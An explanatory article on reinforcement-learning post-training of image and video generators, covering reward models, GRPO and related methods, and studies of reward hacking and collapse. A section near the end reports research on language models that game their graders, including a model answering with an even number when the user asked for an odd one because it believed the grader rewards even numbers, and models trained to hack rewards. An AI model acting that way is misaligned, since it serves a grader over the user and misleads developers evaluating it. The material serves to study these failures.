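# Reward hacking and noise collapse in reinforcement learning post-training of generative models

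## How a generator is trained against a learned judge

Reinforcement learning post-training is a late stage in building a generator, a model that produces images, video or text. By then, the generator has learned from a very large collection of existing material and can produce plausible outputs. Developers have it produce many more outputs, score each one automatically, and adjust the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People can't rate images as fast as training requires, so the scores usually come from a reward model, a learned model that stands in for human judgement.

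This method works well enough to have become routine, but it fails in characteristic ways. Sometimes the generator exploits flaws in the reward, so the score rises while the images get worse, which is called reward hacking. Some runs end with images full of visual noise or with meaningless text. "Noise collapse" is a convenient name for that end state, but researchers have no agreed definition of it, and different faults can cause it. Telling those faults apart requires some knowledge of how the generator, the reward model and the update rule work together.

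### From noise to an image

Most current image and video generators are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, treat the two as versions of one process that differ only in how the noise fades over time. The flow version has the simpler formula. Take a finished image x_0, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and a list x_1 of the same length filled with random numbers. Blend them:

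x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

Here t is the noise level, so the blend x_t is pure noise at t = 1 and the finished image at t = 0. As t changes, x_t moves along a straight line with velocity v = x_1 − x_0. In its original training, the network receives the blend, the noise level and a text prompt, and predicts v. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities.

At generation time there is no x_0 to start from. The sampler draws fresh noise, gets a velocity from the network, takes a small step against it, and repeats:

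x_next = x_t − Δt·v_θ(x_t, t, c)

where Δt is the size of the step, c is the prompt and θ stands for the network's weights. For a single number, suppose x_0 = 0.8 and x_1 = −0.4. Halfway along, the blend is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Subtracting 0.5 × (−1.2) from 0.2 gives 0.8, the right answer in one jump. Real predictions aren't that good. Many different images are compatible with the same noisy blend, and a network with a squared-error loss learns roughly their average, so the sampler moves a little and then computes a new velocity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used 40 steps for ordinary generation with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, and cut that to 10 while collecting training samples, to save computing time.

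The same arithmetic estimates the finished picture from any intermediate point as x_t − t·v_θ. This estimate is blurry at high noise levels, but some training methods score it anyway.

A language model, by contrast, produces tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler draws one, which then stays fixed. The probability of a whole response is the product of these per-token probabilities, as Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model therefore has randomness at every step and an exact probability for its output. A flow model sampled in the usual way has neither, and many of the techniques for training flow models by reinforcement learning exist to make up for that.

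### Where the scores come from

The standard reward model starts from human comparisons. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The model gives each output a single number r, and the fitting procedure assumes that the chance of a person preferring output i to output j is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 22 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the fitting doesn't establish what score an image should get if it is unlike any that people compared.

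For images, the best-known preference scorers are the HPS family (Human Preference Score), PickScore and ImageReward. The first two took CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and tuned it on human choices. ImageReward did the same with a similar network called BLIP. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, moved to Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, which is a large model that takes in pictures and text together. They also had it output a spread as well as a score, to allow for pairs on which people disagree. The amount of human data behind these scorers has grown a good deal:

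| Scorer | Underlying network | Human comparisons in its dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP | 25,000 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million |

Other rewards check whether an image meets a specific requirement in the prompt. GenEval, a benchmark for prompts such as "four cups", runs an object detector over the image and applies a rule to the detections. In the version Liu and colleagues used, the reward for counting is 1 − |found − requested| / requested, so three detected cups out of four earn 0.75. Their text-rendering reward compares the letters that a text reader extracts from the image with the letters the prompt asked for. These rewards have a narrower target than a preference score and don't measure anything outside it, so an ugly picture with four detectable cups earns the full counting reward.

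A developer can also use a vision-language model as a judge by prompting it to grade outputs in words, instead of training it to output a number. Lambert covers the text equivalent under the names generative reward modelling and "LLM-as-a-judge".

The choice of judge visibly affects the generator's images. In a user study in *HPSv3++* (2026), twelve people compared images from two copies of the generator Qwen-Image, which had identical training settings except that one was trained on scores from HPSv3 and the other on scores from its successor. On 100 prompts, they preferred the copy trained with the successor 77.5% of the time. An older result suggests that a judge needs to be better for training a generator than for picking its best images. In the evaluation for *ImageReward* (2023), people compared outputs with those of an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. On real user prompts, the image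 ImageReward scored highest out of 64 won 73% of comparisons, while images from a generator trained on the same score, with an early method called ReFL, won 58%. The win rate dropped similarly for HPS and PickScore. These results come from one training method from 2023, so the size of the gap may differ with newer methods.

### One GRPO update with four images

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a language model on mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues then applied it to flow models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed.

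An update begins with one prompt, say "a red bicycle against a blue door". The generator produces a group of complete outputs for it, called rollouts. Four are enough for an example, though *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The reward model scores each one, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With invented scores, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.07:

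| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | +0.11 | +1.57 |
| B | 0.51 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.71 |
| D | 0.43 | −0.07 | −1.00 |

The update should make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate the average reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory. Subtracting this mean also cancels any constant added to all the scores, which suits reward models fitted to comparisons.

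Unfortunately, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between scores. If the four scores had been 0.5011, 0.5001, 0.4995 and 0.4993, the advantages would have been exactly the same. A gap in the fourth decimal place therefore gives GRPO as strong a training signal as a gap in the second, whether or not the reward model can tell such images apart. Lambert discusses the resulting bias towards groups with little variation and describes a variant that leaves out the division.

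Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers often take several small updates on the same batch. After the first of these, the generator is no longer quite the one that produced the images. The importance ratio keeps track of the difference. For each step of generation it divides the probability of that step under the updated generator by its probability under the one that sampled it. Writing ρ for the ratio and A for the advantage, GRPO maximises, averaged over steps and images,

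min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2. For a step in image A the ratio starts at 1, and the update pushes it up. At ρ = 1.1 the objective is 1.73 and still rising. At ρ = 1.3 the unclipped term would be 2.04, but the clipped one is 1.2 × 1.57 = 1.88. The minimum picks the clipped term, which no longer depends on the weights, so that step stops contributing to the update. For image D, with its advantage of −1, the same thing happens once ρ has fallen below 0.8.

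Clipping only applies when ρ has moved in the direction the advantage favours. If an update aimed at other images raises ρ to 1.3 for a step of image D, whose advantage is −1, the unclipped term is −1.3 and the clipped term is −1.2. The objective takes the minimum, −1.3, so the gradient still pushes the step's probability back down.

What clipping restrains is the reuse of a single batch. *DeepSeekMath* took only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip had nothing to do. And with each new batch the comparison starts afresh from the current generator, so a thousand small permitted moves can still add up to a large one. Many training set-ups therefore add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the generator's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the generator as it was before reinforcement learning:

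penalty = β·KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) = β·E[ log p_θ(x | c) − log p_ref(x | c) ]

E is the average over outputs x from the current generator, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, the images lost their variety.

### Why the sampler has to be random

The update above needs a probability for every step, which a language model supplies. The usual flow sampler is deterministic, so the current blend and the prompt fix the next blend. Liu and colleagues name two obstacles this creates for reinforcement learning. Working out the probabilities under deterministic sampling takes a lot of computation, and rollouts vary only because of their starting noise, which leaves little to compare.

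Their solution was to add a fresh random kick at each step and correct for it:

x_next = x_t − Δt·[ v_θ + (σ²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ) ] + σ·√Δt·ε

Here ε is new random noise (unrelated to the clipping limit) and σ sets its strength. Since x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ is the network's estimate of the pure noise x_1, the added term removes some extra noise to balance the noise that ε adds. The balance is exact with infinitely small steps, so the random sampler then produces the same distribution of images as the deterministic one. It is inexact with ten steps, and Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, found visible noise in the images sent to the reward model.

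Each step is now drawn from a bell curve whose centre the network determines, and the importance ratio is the ratio of the heights of two such curves at the point drawn. The KL penalty simplifies to a weighted squared difference between the velocities of the current and reference models.

To make a step more probable, the update moves the centre of the curve towards the point where the random kick sent that step. For the bicycle prompt, this shifts the generator towards the kicks that produced image A and away from those that produced image D. Every step of image A gets the same advantage, +1.57, even if its kick made the picture worse. Early steps settle an image's composition and late steps settle its detail, so Liu, He and Li's survey covers a family of methods for dividing the credit better among them.

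Even with the crude version, Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on text rendering.

### Passing the reward's gradient back

GRPO needs only the score. But most preference scorers are neural networks, like the generator, so we can also compute how the score would change if each of the generator's weights changed slightly. To compute this gradient, we work backwards from the score through the reward model, the image, and the steps that made the image. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) called their version DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. When they trained on a network's rating of how attractive an image is, DRaFT was over 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning method they compared it with.

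The length of the chain causes problems. The computer has to store or recompute the network's internal values for every step, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient by another factor at each step. If the factor were 1.2, fifty steps would enlarge the gradient about 9,000 times. Clark and colleagues ran into exploding gradients when they carried the gradient back through all 50 steps, and got better results for the computation used by carrying it back through only the last one.

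That shortcut limits what the reward can change, because the last steps happen at low noise levels, where the composition is already settled and only detail remains. Other methods also avoid the full chain. According to Wang and colleagues, ReFL, which is older than DRaFT, stops at a random late step and scores the early guess at the finished image, DRTune spreads the gradient over several steps but cuts the links between them, and LeapAlign replaces the whole path with two long jumps. Their own method, FlowBP, generates the image normally, stores the path, and then recomputes a few of the steps with gradients switched on, so that at most one of the multiplying factors remains.

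Gradient methods can't use a reward that isn't differentiable, such as a count of detected cups. Their efficiency is also a concern, because the gradient indicates exactly which small pixel changes would raise the score, including changes no person would care about. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to make adversarial examples, which are images built to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

### Training on noised copies

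*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for the missing probabilities in a different way. It keeps each image's score but discards the record of how the generator made the image. As in the generator's original training, fresh noise is mixed into a finished image at a randomly chosen level, and the network predicts the velocity. But the images are now the generator's own, and the score determines whether the network should move towards an image or away from it.

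The score first becomes a number r between 0 and 1. The method subtracts the group's mean, divides by a scale Z, limits the result to between −1 and 1, then halves it and adds 0.5. With the four bicycle images and Z = 0.10, r comes to 1.00 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.15 for D. The loss for each noised copy has a positive and a negative part:

r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

Here v is the true velocity for that copy, v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ, and v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ. The velocity v_old comes from the copy of the generator that made the images, and β is a setting of the method with no connection to the KL penalty. The negative part looks odd until one sets β = 1. Then v⁺ is simply the new generator's prediction, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. Fitting the mirror image to a bad picture drives the real prediction the opposite way. For a single noised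 copy the loss is smallest at

v_θ = v_old + (2r − 1)·(v − v_old)

Image A pulls the prediction all the way to A's velocity, and image B pulls it a tenth of the way to B's. Images C and D push the prediction away from their velocities by 0.5 and 0.7 of the distance. An image with an average score has no effect.

The method needs neither a random sampler nor an importance ratio. Zheng and colleagues reached 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 training iterations, against 0.95 for Flow-GRPO after more than 5,000. They describe this as a rise from 0.24, which somewhat overstates the improvement, because 0.24 is the base model's score without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the prompt's influence on the image. With guidance, the same model scores 0.63 before training. The speedup over Flow-GRPO, between 3 and 25 times on the four tasks they tried, seems more informative.

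The method can be fragile. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative part of the loss, the reward collapsed almost at once. Training also became unstable when the copy that generates the images followed the trained model too closely, so they let that copy lag behind. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports a severe loss of image quality when DiffusionNFT was used to train a model on text rendering. This needn't contradict the good all-round scores that Zheng and colleagues published, because they trained on five rewards together, whereas the later comparison trained a separate model on each reward. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

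### What "noise" and "long" refer to

Every diffusion or flow model starts from noise by design. In discussions of training failures, "noise" can also mean several other things, which have largely different remedies.

Leftover noise is visible grain in a training sample that should be finished. It remains because the random sampler added more noise than it removed, as in the images Wang and Yu examined.

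A sample still contains noise partway through generation, and at t = 0.5 it should be half noise. This is a problem only if someone scores the sample at that point with a reward model trained on finished images.

Reward error is a wrong score, which even a clean image can receive. Papers often call it "reward noise" or "label noise". Some of this error is random and starts with the people who made the comparisons. Ma and colleagues put average agreement among annotators at 59.9% for the HPSv2 dataset and 76.5% for their own. Some is systematic, as when a scorer always gives saturated colours higher scores. Averaging over more images reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

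"Long" is ambiguous too. It can describe one generated sequence, such as a minute-long video, or a training run of thousands of updates. *Video Generation Models*, a survey of video post-training by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes how small errors in individual frames accumulate over time and produce faults that a short clip may never show. The generator's weights don't change while this happens. During a long training run the weights do drift, even if the generator only makes still images. A video that falls apart after thirty seconds may therefore come from a generator that had hardly any reinforcement learning, and viewers can't tell from the video alone whether the cause was accumulated frame errors or drift in the weights.

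## What counts as reward hacking in generated images

Reward hacking happens when training raises a generator's score but makes its outputs worse on whatever the score was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress. A program trained on those points found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% higher on average than human players, even though its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way.

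In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list reward gaming, reward overoptimization and specification gaming among the synonyms and close relatives of the term "reward hacking". The more important differences between studies are in what they count as real quality and how far it has to fall before they call it reward hacking.

### How far quality has to fall

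*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The proxy reward used in training is hackable relative to the true reward if some change in behaviour would raise the average proxy reward and lower the average true reward.

The example in the paper is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot follows a fixed plan, because no such plan can gain on the proxy while losing on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may also choose at random among plans, with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only when it ranks all behaviour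 exactly as the true objective does, or when one of the two rewards never varies. Image generators are random by design, so practically every reward for images is hackable in this sense. The definition describes a weakness of rewards and can't be used to determine whether a given training run went wrong.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) says reward hacking occurs when a model trained on a proxy reward earns less true reward than the starting model did. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward on the starting model's outputs, which excludes scores that never tracked it. In one experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, a language model's score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 after training without regularization.

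### Proxy scores and gold scores

Using one reward model to check another goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people for their preferences throughout training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores are the gold scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of text responses, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. Then they optimised language models against each proxy and tracked both its score and the gold score.

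The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose for a while and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted the gold score was

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, and α and β depend on the proxy. Take α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are invented values. The gold score peaks at a divergence of about 7.4, where it is 1.36 above its starting value. It then declines slowly, and the whole gain has gone by a divergence of about 55. Between those two points the model is getting worse but is still better than the original. Gao and colleagues would call this overoptimization, while under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition reward hacking hasn't yet happened. A claim of reward hacking therefore needs a baseline, either the original generator or the best checkpoint along the way.

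Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and so did more comparisons, although Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ·√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible responses, K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. Both limits reflect how slowly the best of many random draws improves as the number of draws grows. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n outputs is about σ·√(2·log n) above the average. Optimising to a divergence of K is roughly like picking the best of e^K outputs, and M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. Once K passes the logarithm,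 further optimisation can't add real quality and may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on text, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve. They selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a generator, so applying the rule to image training is an extrapolation.

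Image researchers use the word "gold" more loosely. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using one reward at a time and no KL penalty. Their gold score is the average of three scorers not used in training (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), scaled so that the generator scores 1 before this training.

| Reward used in training | Steps | That reward, before and after | Gold score after |
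|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 1,860 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Text rendering | 480 | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 1,020 | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 |

In the GenEval and text-rendering runs, the trained reward rose but the gold score ended below its starting value. In the text-rendering run, lettering took up more and more of each picture until the scene described in the prompt had largely disappeared.

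In the PickScore run, the gold score rose by 16%, but the generator drew nearly the same face from every random seed, on bodies with distorted proportions. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all trained on people's choices between pairs of images, so they probably overlook some of the same flaws. A gold score built from such similar models can therefore miss damage that a person would see at once.

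Human raters remain the better check where a study can afford them. They don't always find a problem, so a rising reward alone is not evidence of hacking. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports a blind evaluation in which raters preferred the trained generator's images on held-out prompts, in agreement with the gains in reward.

### Four rewards on one small generator

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares how different rewards affect the same generator, Janus-Pro-1B. This small model produces an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model produces text. It has no diffusion sampler, so leftover noise can't explain the faults in its images.

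The researchers trained the model for about 3,000 steps under each of four reward settings: HPS, the human preference score; Grounding DINO (GDino), an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS combined with GDino. Throughout training, they tracked eight automatic measures, some for visual appeal and some for agreement with the prompt.

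Each reward mostly improved measures of its own kind. Training with GDino or ORM steadily raised the trained score, but HPS, the Aesthetic Score (a network's rating of attractiveness) and DeQA (a measure of image quality) declined. Training with HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered GDino and ORM. No reward consistently improved PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated.

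Training on HPS produced images with vivid colours and striking backgrounds, often at the expense of the objects. *NormGuard* (2026) similarly lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as side effects of optimising PickScore or HPS. GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with the requested object in the middle, which makes sense for rewards that depend only on whether the object is there.

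The HPS run also broke down. Hong and colleagues plot only its first 1,200 steps because the measures begin to collapse shortly afterwards. We can't tell from the falling measures whether the images turned into visual noise, repetitive patterns or something else, so this run counts as a training collapse but not necessarily as noise collapse.

### Broken objects that cost no points

Faults that Hong and colleagues call structural artifacts appeared under all four reward settings. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head.

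A test of whether reward models detect such faults used 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people judged clean and one that they judged to have artifacts. A scorer earned 1 point for rating the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for rating the flawed image higher.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
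| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| GDino | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

With this many pairs, an accuracy of 0.53 is indistinguishable from chance. The Aesthetic Score did worse than chance, so it tended to score the flawed images higher in this sample. GDino and ORM have middling accuracies because they gave most pairs identical scores. When GDino scored two images differently, it was right 46 times out of 59. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", GDino gave both images full marks, while HPS scored the flawed image higher, at 0.2988 against 0.2795 for the clean one.

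ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It needs no new network, because it puts a question to an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model receives an image and a prompt asking whether it contains unintended artifacts, and the score is

p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities it gives to the two answers. Hong and colleagues started from a one-line question and improved it automatically. An algorithm collected the images that the current prompt got wrong, had a language model reflect on the errors and propose new wordings, and kept the wordings that best separated clean images from flawed ones. This took only about 200 example images. The paper doesn't state whether those examples were separate from the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be flattering.

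Hong and colleagues describe these artifacts as a deeper form of reward hacking, in which the generator gets around the need for correct structure, but their measurements support a weaker claim. Under the four original reward settings, the ArtifactReward score failed to rise during training, which doesn't show that the artifacts got worse. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* also gives results on EvalAlign, a benchmark that includes a score for how faithfully an image's content matches reality. The untrained model scored 0.764, and the models trained under the four settings scored between 0.756 and 0.784. The untrained model evidently had much the same fault, and training on the rewards seems mostly to have left it unchanged while changing other things.

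### When a hacked model beats the original

The hardest results to classify come from *WISE* (2025), a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. For example, an image of the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should show mooncakes. Hong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to grade each image for realism, aesthetic quality and consistency with the prompt. They also repeated the training with a larger model, Janus-Pro-7B.

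| Generator | Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | none | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | none | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |

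After training on HPS, the small model made oversaturated images with malformed objects, but still beat the untrained model on all three grades, including realism. Presumably the tested checkpoint was saved before the collapse.

The coarse grading scale partly explains this. The judge grades the whole image 0, 1 or 2, and a 1 for realism means the image is somewhat believable but noticeably flawed. The published figures appear to be these grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If so, HPS training raised the average realism grade from 0.71 to 0.90 out of 2, both below 1. The trained model can therefore draw broken rackets and still score higher than a model whose images were even less convincing.

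The WISE results do not indicate reward hacking in the small model. The score and the measures of quality both rose, and the artifacts are a defect that training failed to fix. The GDino and ORM scores fell during the same run, which is some evidence of reward hacking because the images seem to match the prompt less well, although GPT-4o's consistency grades rose.

The larger model is a much clearer case of hacking. HPS training raised its aesthetic grade but lowered both consistency and realism. The trained model also did worse than the untrained one on EvalAlign and on LMM4LMM, a benchmark that uses two fine-tuned models as judges. HPS is meant to predict which image people would prefer overall, and people presumably care about realism and whether the image matches the prompt, as well as colour.

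HPS training left the two models with nearly the same realism, with one rising from 0.36 to 0.45 and the other falling from 0.55 to 0.47. HPS may steer any generator towards the same glossy look, which is more realistic than a weak model's original output but less realistic than a stronger model's. Two models are weak evidence for this, but it would explain how the same reward can appear to help one generator and harm another. It also implies that results from small models may understate the problem.

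WISE is itself an imperfect measure. Hong and colleagues combine its grades into one total with weights of 0.7 for consistency, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for aesthetics, and HPS training lowered the larger model's total from 0.4685 to 0.4514. *ToolArtist* (2026) gives the official weights as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which put the trained model very slightly ahead, at 0.505 against 0.504. WISE scoring with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o is also dated, and by July 2026 *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) was already calling it a "legacy" protocol.

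Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the small model's realism from 0.4515 to 0.5760 and lowered its aesthetic grade from 0.6115 to 0.5470. Hong and colleagues regard the aesthetic loss as an expected result of less exaggerated colour. The small model's results with other rewards support this. ArtifactReward raised realism in every combination they tried, but it lowered the aesthetic grade only when the combination included HPS. When it was added to GDino or ORM alone, the aesthetic grade rose. So greater realism doesn't seem to reduce aesthetic quality in general, and the generator probably lost the look it had learned from HPS. Even after the loss, its aesthetic grade was well above the untrained model's 0.3790.

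The size of the improvement is less certain, because a vision-language model supplied the new reward and other vision-language models did the grading. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, 2026) tested 20 such models on visible artifacts in generated images. The strongest one flagged 99.37% of the flawed images, but it answered all four questions about the artifact correctly for only 53.26% of them. Sensitive models also tended to report artifacts that weren't there. A generator trained on such a judge might learn to avoid whatever triggers a report of an artifact, even if that isn't the actual defect, and a similar judge might not detect the problem.

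### Overfitting and fair trades

A hacked generator keeps its high score on new prompts, whereas an overfitted model does well only on the examples it trained on. Wang, Liang and colleagues measured the GenEval score of 0.94 on validation prompts, but the gold score still dropped, so the generator had learned partly the wrong thing. Training on more varied prompts is a standard remedy for overfitting, but it wouldn't correct a reward that gives high scores to bad images. Some papers blur the distinction by describing a hacked generator as one that "overfits the reward."

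Trade-offs are harder to separate from reward hacking, because a narrow reward can be an accurate measure of its own target. A generator trained to draw the requested number of cups may get better at that and worse at lighting. This is a trade-off if the developer cared most about the count and accepts the worse lighting, but it is reward hacking if the developer was using the count as a proxy for overall image quality.

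One useful test is whether another training method reaches the same score with less damage. On text rendering, ordinary Flow-GRPO reached 0.94 with a gold score of 0.88, whereas Wang, Liang and colleagues' modified version reached 0.93 with a gold score of 0.99. Legible text therefore didn't require nearly all of that damage. *ReCAST* (2026) similarly compares a baseline and a new method that tied on every reward they optimised in a GenEval setting. The baseline's images scored below the untrained generator's on three of four held-out judges. The new method recovered the loss completely on two of those three and partly on the third, HPSv3. A loss that persists under the best available method is more likely to be a real trade-off.

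### Hacking without any idea of a grader

Writers on language models also discuss reward-seeking, which differs from reward hacking in that it concerns the reasons for a model's behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a language model for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

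Researchers measured reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite contents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the users or developers want the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The model is reward-seeking if each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader rewards. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards were also reward-seeking. For one of them, the gap between the copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

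Reward hacking and reward-seeking often go together, but Højmark and colleagues note that neither implies the other. A coding model may have learned to skip difficult tests, which earns reward, without reasoning about who checks the tests. A reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn it. It hypothesises that more varied training makes such reasoning more likely.

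An image generator can hack its reward without any representation of HPS, a grader or the fact that it is being scored. If the most saturated of four bicycle pictures happens to get the highest score, the GRPO update makes the steps that produced it more probable, and the next batch is a little more saturated. After a thousand such updates, the colours are garish and the score is excellent.

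## Why reward models give high scores to bad outputs

Researchers have different explanations for why a reward model gives the most garish of four pictures the highest score. Some argue that training pushes the generator toward outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Others argue that invisible changes to a picture can raise its score sharply. The simplest explanation is that the reward model measures the wrong thing, even on ordinary outputs. Each explanation has a corresponding fix, and if the fix works, that is some evidence for the explanation.

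### Outputs unlike the training data

Human comparisons don't determine a reward model's scores for outputs unlike the ones people compared. Training moves the generator towards whatever scores highest, and nothing in the reward keeps its outputs similar to the compared ones. If some dissimilar outputs are bad but score highly, the generator will eventually produce them.

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open text-to-video generator. The paper's reward model scores latents, the compressed form in which the generator builds a video, so it can score a half-finished video without turning it into frames. It takes features from an early layer of the generator's network, and a small added network, the head, turns them into a score between 0 and 1. Su and colleagues fitted the head to preference pairs, froze it, and trained the generator to raise the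 score.

With no other restraint, the score reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur at update 15, had grid-like artifacts by update 24, and had collapsed by update 100. In another run, the generator also continued its original training on real videos, which slowed the decline:

| Updates | Mean score, real videos | Mean score, generated videos | Generated videos with clear motion | Imaging quality |
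|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 68.1% | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 54.2% | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 27.8% | 64.2 |

The generated videos clustered in a part of the feature space that contains few real videos. Su and colleagues found that only 1.3% of the samples' nearest neighbours came from the other group.

The first row of the table shows that the reward model scored generated videos 0.12 higher than real ones before any of this training. A thousand updates widened the gap to 0.24. The generator had moved away from the reward model's training data, and its outputs there scored too high. That shift made the existing error worse, but it doesn't explain where the error came from.

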